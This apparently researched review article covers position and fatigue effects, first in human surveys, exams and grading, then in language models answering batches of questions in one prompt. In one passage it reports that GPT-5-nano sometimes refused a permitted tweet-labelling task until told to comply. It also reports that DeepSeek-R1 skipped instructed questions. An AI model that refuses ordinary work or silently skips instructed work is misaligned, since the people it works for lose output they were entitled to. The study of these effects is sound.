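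Item-response models usually estimate each difficulty $b_i$ separately. With a large pool of items, a researcher can instead treat the difficulties as random effects, assumed to come from a common bell curve. Rose and colleagues did this because separate estimates for 339 questions would have been impractical. The slope can also vary by item, which is useful because position can affect some items more than others. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* reports that on the Graduate Record Exam, moving an item from early to late changed the share of correct answers by anything from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 3. However, testing each item separately raises the risk of false positives. Sideridis, Hamed and Jaffari (2023), in *The item position effects in international examinations*, compared five orders of a Saudi teacher licensing exam and found that 11.1%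 of their tests for a position effect were significant, but none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

The effect of position may not be linear. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010) describes a test in which four items took turns in the 1st, 9th, 17th and 25th positions. People spent a median of 69 seconds on one of these items when it came first, and 36, 34 and 34 seconds in the later positions. Almost all of the drop came between the 1st and 9th positions, but a single slope would have spread it over all 25. Separate terms for the first position, or for groups of positions, would show this. Separating fatigue from carryover or prompt length takes further terms, such as the share of earlier verdicts that were fails, and an experiment that varies them independently of position.

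### How many answers it takes

Small position effects need large samples. Suppose that an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 81% to 79%, with the usual 5% threshold for significance. If all the answers are independent, the number needed in each position is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3198}{0.0004} \approx 6{,}300,$$

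or about 12,600 answers in all. A 1-point fall would take about 25,000 in each position. An experiment with a few hundred answers can't rule out effects of this size, and a "no significant effect" from one tells us little.

Comparing the same items in both positions takes fewer answers than comparing different items in each. The number needed depends on how many items change between right and wrong. Suppose the model gets 6% of items right only when they come early and 4% right only when they come late, a net fall of 2 points. Detecting that fall takes about 1,960 items, each asked in both positions, or about 3,900 answers. If only 5% of items change and the net fall is the same, about 980 items are enough. The advantage disappears if answers are so unstable that an item's early result doesn't help predict its late one.

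Clustering, by contrast, increases the number of answers needed. Answers in one prompt share a context, so a model that misreads the instructions may get them all wrong. This matters most when an experiment assigns whole prompts to different arms, for example to compare batch lengths. With 50 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.05 between them, each arm needs $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$ times as many answers, which raises 6,300 to about 21,600, or some 430 prompts. Comparing early and late slots within the same prompts avoids most of this increase, because a prompt that goes badly from the start lowers accuracy in both.

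### Asking the same item again

Each Brazilian student got one booklet a day. Reyes could measure the average effect of position by comparing students with different booklets, but no student answered the same question both early and late. To estimate each student's endurance, Reyes therefore had to adjust for question difficulty using other test takers' results, and assume that no other feature of the questions mattered. When used to estimate the average effect, this method gave 5.8 points a day, while comparing booklets gave 7.2.

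A language model can grade the same essay in every slot without remembering it, because each run can start in a fresh context. A human grader would remember the essay by the second or third round, and would also be tired. If the model grades 25 essays in all 25 rotations of their order, it gives 625 verdicts, one for each essay in each slot, so the experimenter can compare each essay's verdicts across slots. The experimenter can then repeat the process from other starting orders, or keep one essay in slot 14 and reshuffle the rest.

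Repeating an identical prompt adds almost no information when the model is set to always pick the most probable token, because the output is nearly the same each time. A company may also update a hosted model halfway through an experiment. If all the early-slot runs took place in one week and all the late-slot runs in the next, the update would look like a position effect, so it is safer to mix the orders throughout the experiment. Collecting 10,000 verdicts on the same 25 essays can show precisely how a model treats those essays in late slots, but estimating the effect for essays in general requires more essays.

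## Experiments and records on human respondents, test takers and graders

People usually do slightly worse on an item late in a long survey, exam or pile of essays than they would have done on the same item earlier. When researchers randomised the order or the length, most of the effects were a few percentage points. Larger effects tend to come from records in which nobody controlled the order, and some of those turn out to be smaller when examined more closely.

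### Survey respondents

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, randomized the order of question blocks in a web questionnaire, so the same questions came early for some people and late for others. When a block came late, people answered faster, wrote shorter answers to open questions and gave more uniform ratings in grids. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) note that people in this experiment also skipped more questions near the end, although other researchers describe that effect as weak.

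Speeding up is the least convincing of these signs, because practice also makes people faster. In the 2010 test described earlier, people halved their time between the first and ninth positions and then hardly sped up, which looks more like getting used to a task than tiring of it. Practice doesn't obviously explain why people write less. Schmidt, in *Effects of Respondent and Survey Characteristics on the Response*, also found that open questions in German election surveys from 2009 to 2015 got fewer interpretable answers the closer they were to the end. Those surveys may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised order would give.

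The telephone experiment with interviews of 60, 45 or 30 minutes gave more mixed results. Roberts, Eva and colleagues (2010) ran it in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland and reported it in *Data Quality in Telephone Surveys and the Effect of Questionnaire Length*. All respondents answered the same wellbeing module, after 141, 86 or 36 other items. The researchers scored each respondent from 0 to 1 on how often they gave certain kinds of answer.

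| Average score | After 36 items | After 86 items | After 141 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category, fully labelled scales | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Last category, fully labelled scales | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First point, scales labelled only at the ends | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Last point, scales labelled only at the ends | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Midpoint | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| "Agree" | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
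| Same rating for many items | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

People who had already answered more questions chose the ends of scales more often, as the researchers had predicted. But they were no more likely to repeat the same rating, and they agreed with statements slightly less often. They also chose the midpoint less often, although the researchers had expected tired people to prefer it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the increase in choosing the first category on fully labelled scales was only borderline significant, and the changes in choosing the last category on those scales and in agreeing with statements were no longer significant. The effects on midpoints and on scales labelled only at the ends remained. Roberts, Eva and colleagues concluded that the results gave "only partial support" to the idea that long questionnaires cause satisficing.

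Even the positive results are hard to attribute to tiredness. The 36-item group had already done a 30-minute interview on another day, and the wellbeing questions came early in their second one. They may have answered more politely and less extremely because they had spoken to an interviewer before. The 141-item group had just answered questions about the timing of life events, while the other two groups had just answered ones about religion and identity. So no two groups differed only in workload. Workload may have had no effect on repeated ratings because the sets mixed positive and negative statements, and giving them all the same rating would have been self-contradictory.

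Holbrook and colleagues analyzed 548 Gallup experiments, all on response order. Across these experiments, people chose an option 2.19 percentage points more often when they heard it last than when they heard it first. Only 19.2% of the experiments showed a significant recency effect on their own. This is unsurprising because the average experiment had 853 people, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points for the difference on an evenly split question.

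The increase of 0.03 points per earlier question adds up to about 2.3 points over 78 questions, enough to double the average order effect. However, Gallup didn't assign the number of earlier questions at random, so questions that came late may have differed in ways the analysis missed. Satisficing theory also predicts that a long interview worsens the answers of less able respondents most. The order effect was larger among people who hadn't finished high school (2.89 points) than among those with some college education (0.57 points), but its growth over the interview didn't differ significantly by education.

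A small average effect can hide a much larger one for some respondents and questions. In experiments over three years, 6,291 people gave opinions on 40 issues before the US Supreme Court, with the options in random order. Options listed at the top had an overall advantage of 2.8 percentage points, but the predicted advantage was 17.4 points among people who knew little about the issues and got long questions. Neither education nor question complexity made a difference. These figures concern option order, not fatigue.

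Kraemer, Silber and colleagues (2023), in *Satisficing Response Behavior Across Time*, tested whether fatigue builds up from one survey to the next. They gave people six online surveys, one every month or every three months, and each survey after the first took about 15 minutes. A random half of the respondents got the same target questions each time, and the others got them only in the last survey. People satisficed in all six surveys, but no more in the later ones. Between 36% and 47% of respondents had dropped out by the end, which could have hidden an increase if the most bored people left. Still, the result fits the ordinary view that a break ends this kind of fatigue.

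### Test takers

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science every three years. Students work for two hours, and the same questions appear in different places in different booklets, as in the Brazilian exam.

*Females show more sustained performance during test-taking than males* used the 2009 round, which balanced reading questions, where girls do better, against mathematics and science questions, where boys do better. In Ireland, the paper's example, both sexes were less likely to answer a question correctly the later it came, but girls' performance fell less. *The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated* reports that other researchers have found declines in the 2006, 2009 and 2012 rounds, especially strong among boys and students from poorer backgrounds.

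The size of the decline also varies between countries, which affects their rankings. *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* points out that some analysts define a student's ability as performance in the first position and adjust the later results to match. Under that definition, a country whose students start well but do worse later ranks higher than it would on an average over the whole test. Neither choice is simply correct, because an employer might care about the first half hour or about the whole two hours.

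Adaptive tests, in which the computer chooses questions to suit each student, bring back the confound that rotating booklets remove, because the software may pick some questions mostly at the start and others mostly at the end. *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA* describes a remedy, which is to split each subject's questions into two pools of 18 and balance how often each pool comes first.

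Researchers agree less on what the decline measures. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* treats position effects as a sign that ability scores also reflect something else, such as mental fatigue. *The Relationship Between Internet Use, Achievement, and Persistence in Digital Tasks* uses the decline as a measure of persistence. For each country, it compares the odds of answering a reading question correctly at the start and end of PISA.

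Motivation, rather than persistence, could explain position effects in PISA, because the results have no consequences for students. *Test-Taking Motivation in Education Students* cites research in which apprentices put in less effort as a test went on. It also cites estimates that motivation explained from 1% to 29% of the variance in PISA mathematics results, a range too wide to show how much motivation matters.

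Low stakes can't be the whole explanation, though. Brazilian students have strong reasons to do well on their college admission exam, and Reyes still found that performance fell by 7.2 percentage points over a day of 90 questions. A fixed time limit could contribute in any of these tests, since students who work slowly at first have to rush at the end. The earlier questions would still be causing the decline, but students would need more time rather than rest to avoid it.

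Questions in an intelligence test are often very similar, so people can learn how to solve them as they go. *The Prediction of Students' Academic Performance With Fluid Intelligence* reports that people's responses become more consistent as such tests continue, and that several studies attribute this to learning. Learning would raise scores late in the test while fatigue lowers them, so scores that stay level could reflect both effects cancelling out.

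A general loss of persistence also cannot explain why the German vocational students found reading harder after mathematics but easier after science. The fall in test scores is therefore a well-established effect of position, but its cause probably varies with the test.

### Graders

The largest dataset on human grading comes from Canvas, an online system for submitting and marking coursework. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, studied University of Michigan records from 2014 to 2022. They excluded simple pass/fail tasks, attendance marks and other unsuitable records, which left about 10 million human-graded submissions. They compared submissions by the order in which each grader marked them, adjusting for students' previous results and backgrounds, the order of submission and differences between graders.

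Pei and colleagues found that work graded in positions 50 to 60 scored 0.2 standard deviations lower than the first ten pieces, and that graders' comments on it were 0.13 standard deviations more negative and 0.08 less polite. Because graders might give lower grades by getting better at spotting mistakes, they also looked at whether students questioned their grades or asked for new ones. Both happened more often with later-graded work, even after adjusting for the score. They took this as a sign that grading quality falls. The evidence is suggestive, but a rude comment could also provoke a complaint about an accurate grade.

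Graders chose their own order, so the fall in grades may not be due to fatigue. Someone who marks the clear, strong essays first and leaves the confusing ones until later will give lower grades as they go, even without getting tired. Removing the last 10% of submissions didn't change the result much, but the fall looks steeper among graders who jumped around the list, who had the most freedom to postpone confusing essays.

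Surnames give a better test of position effects. Canvas lists submissions alphabetically by surname, and most graders keep that order. When they did, students whose surnames begin with A were graded eighth on average, and those with Z fortieth. Compared with grading in no particular order, surname order raised grades at the start of the alphabet and lowered them at the end. The advantage reversed when graders worked from Z to A, which is hard to explain by a tendency to put off weak essays.

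The surname effect is much smaller. Pei and colleagues put it at about 0.15 standard deviations in their text, but their chart shows about 0.02. UMSI's *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2024), the university's own account, reports 0.3 points out of 100 in each direction, or a gap of 0.6 points between early and late surnames. That agrees with the chart if grades have a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is plausible. On the same scale, the 0.2 standard deviations between the first ten pieces and the fifties would be 3 points. If position caused all of that difference, moving from eighth to fortieth place should lower a grade by well over a point. The surname gap is only 0.6 points, which suggests that some of the 3 points came from which work graders left until last, although the surname groups are too broad for an exact comparison.

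A student whose name starts with W is near the end of the list in almost every course, so the 0.6-point losses, though each hardly matters on its own, don't cancel out as they would with a random order. In May 2024, Canvas added an option to randomise the order after the company saw a draft of the research, according to The Hechinger Report.

Pei told the university that the team "kind of suspect" fatigue, but the data can't distinguish fatigue from carryover. One explanation that Pei and colleagues review is generosity erosion, in which evaluators who have been generous so far become more likely to fail the next candidate. A grader who starts out lenient and then becomes stricter to compensate would produce the same slope without being tired.

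### One decision after another

Carryover is clearer in pairs of successive decisions. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. All three groups leaned toward the opposite of their previous decision, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the case. Asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had accepted the previous one.

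Chen, Moskowitz and Shue favor the gambler's fallacy as the explanation, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. A judge who has just granted asylum twice may feel that a third strong case in a row is unlikely and look harder for reasons to refuse. The tendency to decide against the run was stronger after longer runs, among less experienced people and when accuracy was rewarded less. They couldn't completely rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks weak beside a strong one.

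Neither explanation requires the judge to be tired, so the effect can be as strong on the second case of the day as on the twentieth. The average acceptance rate need not change either, because each decision makes the opposite decision more likely in the next case.

### The dispute over decision fatigue

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones accumulates. The best-known example comes from Israeli parole hearings, where Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break.

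An effect that large would be much bigger than any other in this section, but critics soon argued that it was an overestimate. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session. If so, part of the fall came from the order of the cases, just as accuracy falls over the course of a test that has its hard questions at the end.

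Medical researchers have made similar claims, linking time of day or time since a break to antibiotic prescriptions, opioid prescriptions, surgery recommendations and handwashing. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) looked at about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a Scottish medical helpline. Nurses gave more cautious advice as the time since their last break increased. Sending a caller to see someone the same day is clinically safe and may take less thought than working out whether the caller can wait.

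Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested for decision fatigue on a similar Swedish helpline. They worried that researchers could explain almost any pattern as decision fatigue after seeing it. So they used 203,100 judgements by 200 nurses to work out suitable tests, then had a journal approve their predictions and analysis before they ran the main study. They predicted that tired nurses would fall back more often on the urgency rating they used most, and would give higher ratings overall.

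The researchers compared nurses during the hours when two shifts overlapped. Nurses near the end of the morning shift and nurses who had just started the afternoon shift then took calls from the same queue, assigned more or less at random. They avoided comparing mornings with evenings because patients who call late may be sicker. A second comparison used calls just before and just after breaks in busy periods.

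Neither prediction held up in either comparison. The data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, depends on the effect sizes the researchers considered plausible beforehand, so a very small effect could still exist, as Andersson and colleagues acknowledge. The study measured how urgent the nurses judged each call to be, not whether they were right. A tired nurse who overrated some calls and underrated others might leave the average unchanged.

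Laboratory work has cast doubt on a related theory, ego depletion, which holds that self-control runs down with use. In 2016, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. Those who had first done a task demanding self-control did 0.04 standard deviations worse on the next one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The first task was short, so the experiment is weak evidence about fatigue over a whole shift. Still, the Swedish and laboratory results together make it unsafe to assume that every series of hard decisions causes a measurable decline.

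### How firm the human effects are

The fall in test scores has the strongest support, because it appears in millions of exams with randomly assigned booklets and recurs in several rounds of PISA. Galesic and Bosnjak's web survey gives similarly direct evidence that people write less and vary their ratings less in late blocks. The effects on telephone answers and grades are smaller or come from studies with weaker designs.

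| Effect | Size | Basis for comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same exam question answered later | 7.2 points over 90 questions | Random booklets | Firm, but cause disputed |
| Shorter and more uniform answers late in a web survey | Varies by measure | Random block order | Firm in direction; fits reduced effort |
| More end-of-scale answers after 141 items than after 36 | 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Random interview length, with other differences | Small and uncertain |
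| Growth in recency over a telephone interview | 0.03 points per question | Number of earlier questions not randomised | Small |
| Lower grades for late surnames | 0.6 points out of 100 | Surname order against other orders | Small; fatigue or carryover |
| Leaning away from the previous decision | Up to 3.3 points for asylum judges | Successive cases | Carryover |
| Higher urgency ratings from tired nurses | None found | Overlapping shifts and breaks | No support in the best test |

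If a language model's accuracy fell as fast as the Brazilian students' did, it would drop only about 2 percentage points over a batch of 25 items, probably too little to detect in an experiment with a few hundred answers.

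## Experiments in which models answer many questions in one context

Brazilian students' accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points over a day of 90 exam questions. Some language models' accuracy falls four times as much when a prompt contains only two to five questions, while others label a hundred texts at once with hardly any loss. Much of the difference seems to come from how much reasoning each question needs.

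Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) coined the term "batch prompting" in *Batch Prompting*, which aimed to cut costs. They gave OpenAI's Codex model up to six numbered questions at a time and compared its accuracy with one question per prompt on ten test sets. With the best batch size for each set, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.0. The 4-point loss came on the hardest set for Codex. Accuracy typically fell as batches grew, and it dropped markedly at six questions on four of the five sets they examined more closely. Long inputs also made batching riskier. When each question came with a table, accuracy fell most steeply if the prompt included rows from the table as well as its column names.

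### Hard problems in one prompt

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models, most of them reasoning models, on seven benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to programming. Each prompt contained several questions and an instruction to answer them one by one. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of correct answers with one question per prompt, and the second is the average over four larger batch sizes. R1-Distill-7B is a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

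| Benchmark | Questions per prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 3 to 12 | 96.2 → 96.2 | 93.7 → 93.1 | 89.5 → 89.1 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 3 to 9 | 97.0 → 92.1 | 90.0 → 82.4 | 93.0 → 66.8 |
| AIME 2024 (invitational mathematics contest) | 2 to 5 | 81.7 → 52.5 | 73.3 → 49.7 | 54.2 → 16.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 2 to 5 | 70.2 → 64.6 | 76.3 → 73.1 | 51.0 → 31.7 |
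| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 2 to 5 | 63.4 → 40.8 | 70.6 → 63.1 | 37.6 → 2.9 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost nothing on GSM8K, with up to 12 questions per prompt, and 29 points on AIME 2024, with no more than five, so the number of questions can't explain these results. Difficulty explains more, but not everything. DeepSeek-R1 scores much lower on GPQA Diamond than on MATH500 when it answers one question at a time, but it lost about the same on both when prompts held several. GPQA is multiple-choice, so its questions may need less working than contest problems, and guessing among four options keeps scores from falling very far. Within MATH500, a 32-billion-parameter relative of R1-Distill-7B scored higher on precalculus than on pre-algebra with one question per prompt (98.2% against 94.3%), but lower with nine (90.7% against 92.5%).

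Accuracy can also drop on easy questions. Nemotron-Nano-8B handled contest problems better than most models of its size, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.4% with one question to 18.7% with twelve.

### Accuracy by slot

Pan and colleagues rotated each question through every position, so a decline can't be due to harder questions coming last. Models were consistently more accurate on early questions, and accuracy in later positions tended to fall further as prompts grew longer. Earlier work on text classification had found almost no effect of position, which Pan and colleagues attribute to its simpler tasks.

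They sorted the errors that four of the models made on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1 often concentrated on the first question and skipped others, despite the instruction to answer them all. Skipped questions and faulty reasoning together accounted for 42% of its loss. Skipping questions is one of the few ways a model can do less work, so it resembles satisficing more than a wrong label does. But DeepSeek-R1 could skip questions after a single problem, which looks more like losing track of the instructions than fatigue, even if that problem took thousands of tokens.

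Smaller models also failed in other ways. Light-R1-7B often repeated a phrase endlessly or reached the limit on output length, and these two faults made up 48.9% of its errors. It solved 55.8% of the AIME 2024 problems one at a time, but an average of only 6.3% when each prompt held five. Even if all its correct answers had been to the first question in each prompt, its accuracy on that question would have been only 31%, a drop of at least 24 points. Fatigue can't explain this drop, because the model had completed no work before the first question. But a response that reaches the length limit may never get to its list of final answers, and then the first question fails along with the rest.

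### Spending too much on the first question

A shared limit on output could produce something like fatigue if the early questions use up most of it. Pan and colleagues split responses to AIME problems by hand and counted the tokens spent on each question. R1-Distill-7B used a large share of its tokens on the first question. DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron-Nano, which did better overall, wrote less about the first question when others followed it.

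When Pan and colleagues raised the limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens for R1-Distill-7B and its 32-billion-parameter relative, scores on AIME 2024 barely changed. The smaller model went from 16.5% to 16.2% and the larger one from 52.5% to 52.8%. The official limit therefore explains little or none of the loss for these two models. The result is weaker evidence about limits that a model has learned, because a model that has learned to finish after a certain length won't use the extra room, and one caught in a loop will fill it with the same phrase.

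*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) uses the term *implicit budgeting* and cites evidence that extra tasks or irrelevant text can shorten a model's reasoning. It also cites another study, in which Fan and colleagues found that models often reason more about the questions at the start of a prompt than about those worth the most marks. This resembles a student running out of time in an exam more than one getting tired.

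Training models to reason more briefly made them lose much less accuracy when a prompt contained many questions. L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max, whose training rewarded shorter reasoning, and R1-Distill-1.5B both scored 83.4% on MATH500 with one question per prompt. With nine, L1-Qwen-1.5B-Max scored 67.1% and R1-Distill-1.5B scored 22.4%. Training for accuracy alone could make the loss larger. AReaL-boba-RL-7B, a further-trained version of R1-Distill-7B, scored 2 points higher than the original on single questions but 11 points lower with nine. In surveys of people, shorter answers suggest falling effort, but among these models, the ones that wrote less lost less accuracy.

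Pan and colleagues also ranked problems by how often R1-Distill-7B failed them, and found that models scored higher overall when the easy ones came first. This fits one possible sign of fatigue, that later answers get worse when the earlier work is more demanding. But hard problems also lead to longer working, which fills the context and uses up output. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of length, an experimenter could replace the working on a hard first problem with unrelated text of the same length and see whether the later answers improve.

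### Labelling tweets by the hundred

Labelling short texts needs far less output, since each answer can be a single word. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs by classifying one text*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, putting 1 to 1,000 tweets in each prompt. Human coders had already labelled the tweets for relevance, topic, stance and whether they concerned a problem or a solution.

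Six of the eight models lost less than 2 points when the number of tweets per prompt rose from 1 to 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000 tweets, where the models from Google and Alibaba lost 3 or 4. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points from 250 tweets upwards, partly because much of their output was in a format the researchers' software couldn't read.

The two models that collapsed were also the only ones that reasoned before answering. Pipal and colleagues turned reasoning off in the other six, but could only set it to "low" in these two. That would fit the trouble reasoning models had in REST, but these were also the only OpenAI models and the only ones run at a high randomness setting, so it is unclear from this experiment which difference mattered. GPT-5-nano's performance had begun to decline with just five tweets. In large batches it sometimes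 refused the task, until the researchers added an instruction to comply.

Batching affected the four labels differently. At 1,000 tweets per prompt, most models had lost 5 to 9 points on relevance. Several models improved on the topic label as batches grew, possibly because seeing many tweets together helped them tell the topics apart. The topic result at 1,000 is uncertain, though, because only 611 tweets had a topic label and a single response covered them all.

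Pipal and colleagues also tested whether accuracy falls because prompts are long or because tasks are complicated. With 25 tweets in each prompt, they asked for 25 different labels per tweet instead of one. Seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points of accuracy, and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. They then asked for only four labels and added background text until the prompt was as long as the 25-label prompt. Accuracy was the same as with four labels and no added text, so the earlier losses came from the extra labels rather than the prompt's length.

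This control concerns the number of labels per tweet, not the number of tweets. The padding came to about 3,400 tokens, whereas a thousand tweets can run to tens of thousands. The control therefore doesn't rule out prompt length as a cause of the losses in the largest batches.

Other models lost accuracy at much smaller batch sizes. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on batches of 1 to 64 items. Accuracy was fairly stable below about 16 items when the models sorted news stories by topic and below about 8 when they solved GSM8K problems. In larger batches it fell sharply, most of all in the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters.

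*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) compared five batch sizes with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy fell noticeably at 1,000 texts per prompt, especially for GPT-4o. In more than half of the configurations, one text per prompt was not the most accurate choice. This is not evidence that batching helps, because if batch size made no difference, single texts would come first only about a fifth of the time.

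Batching can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), models corrected the grammar of many unrelated sentences in one prompt. As batches grew, a larger share of their corrections were right, but they left more errors uncorrected. Tiredness might explain why a human proofreader missed more errors late in the day, but it wouldn't be expected to improve their corrections. Greater caution explains both changes. Accuracy can also stay stable while verdicts on individual items change, as Xie and Alanwar found with graders.

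### Batches without usable answers

Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, compared prompts containing one item with prompts containing ten on 34 political science tasks, using five models that ran on a laptop. Hilbig scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of true cases the model finds. Batching changed each model's average F1 by between −0.025 and +0.010. Models sometimes return a batch with labels missing or in a format that software can't read, and these scores count such unusable answers as failures.

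Although the averages are small, some models gave unusable answers for more than half the items on a task. With one item per prompt, 95 of 147,825 answers in the main benchmark were unusable. With ten, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable answers for 72% of the items on one task, and Qwen3-30B-A3B for 51% on another. In a separate test, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 did so for 68% of the items on that second task. Hilbig's set-up capped responses at 1,024 tokens for the laptop models and 2,000 for OpenAI's. If those caps also applied to ten items at once, some responses may have been too long to finish.

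Results can depend on how researchers count items that receive no prediction. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) reports an F1 of 82% for batches of 10 and 83% for batches of 50, while the share of items without a prediction rose from 2.9% to 41.5%. If those items counted as misses, the model could have found at most 58.5% of the true cases in batches of 50, and F1 could not have exceeded about 74%, so the reported 83% must exclude most of them. The researchers attribute the missing predictions to batches too large for the context window, which is a capacity limit rather than fatigue.

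An experimenter looking for fatigue has to count unanswered items separately from wrong answers. Suppose a model labels the first 30 of 50 items correctly and then stops. Its accuracy is 100% on the items it answered. If the missing answers count as errors, its accuracy is 60% over the whole batch and drops to zero after item 30. Neither result is evidence that the model gradually became less careful.

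### When related questions help

Batching can also improve answers. In *SCBO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to predict how particular people would answer survey questions, given each person's demographic profile and some of their known answers. Putting related questions in one prompt raised accuracy in 46 of the 48 combinations of survey, model and number of known answers. With one known answer per question, batching raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on the World Values Survey from 50.5% to 55.1%.

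The batched and comparison prompts also differed in how many known answers they contained. In a batch of ten questions with one known answer each, the model can use up to ten known answers for every prediction, while the comparison prompt contains only one. When Li and colleagues grouped questions at random instead of by subject, accuracy fell more than when they removed any other part of the method. Cheng and colleagues had found no benefit from grouping similar questions, but their test items weren't the opinions of a single person. Someone's view on the importance of religion is a useful clue to their view on same-sex marriage, so carryover from one answer to the next can help here.

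Accuracy with DeepSeek-V4-Flash peaked at around 8 to 16 questions per batch, then levelled off or fell slightly. Putting the easier questions first helped, as it had in REST, but here a question counted as easier if a similar question with a known answer was available. This order made the early predictions more likely to be right, and the later ones could build on them.

### Five facts in one answer

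For *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) wrote 600 long questions that each asked for five facts from a Wikipedia article. They put these questions to 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and also asked the models for each fact separately. In the long answers, the models got the first fact right 51.3% of the time and the fifth 30.1%, a drop of about 5 percentage points per position.

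That is a steep decline for such short answers, but the paper doesn't mention rotating the order of the facts. A language model wrote the questions from the text of each article, and it may have started with prominent facts and moved on to obscure ones. The answers to the separate questions could help test this. If the models also did worse on the fifth facts when asked about them alone, at least part of the decline came from those facts being harder.

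Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found streaks. The next fact was correct 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row, and 24% of the time after three errors in a row. They interpret this as momentum, in which a right or wrong answer makes another of the same kind more likely. That is possible, but streaks would appear even if no answer influenced the next, because half of the articles were among the most viewed in their category and half were among the least viewed. A model will get most facts right about a famous subject it knows well, and most facts wrong about an obscure subject it knows little about.

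### Repeated questions and harder follow-ups

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) tested directly for fatigue in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*. They had seen accuracy fall when they repeatedly challenged a model's answer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, dropped from 40.7% to a low of 30.1% on mathematics questions when it was told to "Think again" on every new turn. To check whether the number of turns caused the drop, they took 500 of the questions and repeated each one nine times instead of challenging the answer. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so most of the original drop came from the challenge.

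This is evidence that repetition alone does not cause a decline. But it is a weak test of effort, because the model could see and copy its earlier answers. Ten new problems of equal difficulty would each require new work.

A model can answer the same question differently when it appears twice in one request. *JevBench* (2026), which tests models that output probabilities for decisions, includes a test for this. OpenThai-SystemOne, which reads all the questions as one sequence, passed only 67% of the time. The second copy comes after the first, so the model computes the second answer from a different context, even when the request contains few questions.

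*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) is a more realistic test, built from 238 exchanges between patients and doctors on a Reddit medical forum. Five models answered each patient's questions in turn, and GPT-4o graded the responses against the doctors' answers on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 72.3 to 47.3.

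Munnangi and Savage then replaced the models' earlier answers with the doctors'. If the models' own mistakes had caused the decline, this should have raised their scores. GPT-5 scored even lower on the third question, at 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse. Claude Haiku improved slightly, to 50.8, so its own earlier answers may have lowered its score somewhat. Munnangi and Savage conclude that scores declined mostly because the follow-up questions were harder.

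That argument has one gap, because the replacement removed the models' earlier errors but the third question still came after two others. The doctors' answers averaged 62 words, against 386 for GPT-5's, which made the conversation much shorter. GPT-5 still did no better, so a long context is unlikely to explain its decline. The short answers could also have lowered scores if the models copied their brevity and left out advice that the grader expected.

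### Differences between models

Two models with similar scores on single questions can score very differently when a prompt contains several. On MATH500, R1-Distill-7B fell from 93.0% on single questions to 66.8% with several per prompt, while the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 94.6% to 89.0%. Pipal and colleagues likewise found that the choice of model mattered more than the batch size.

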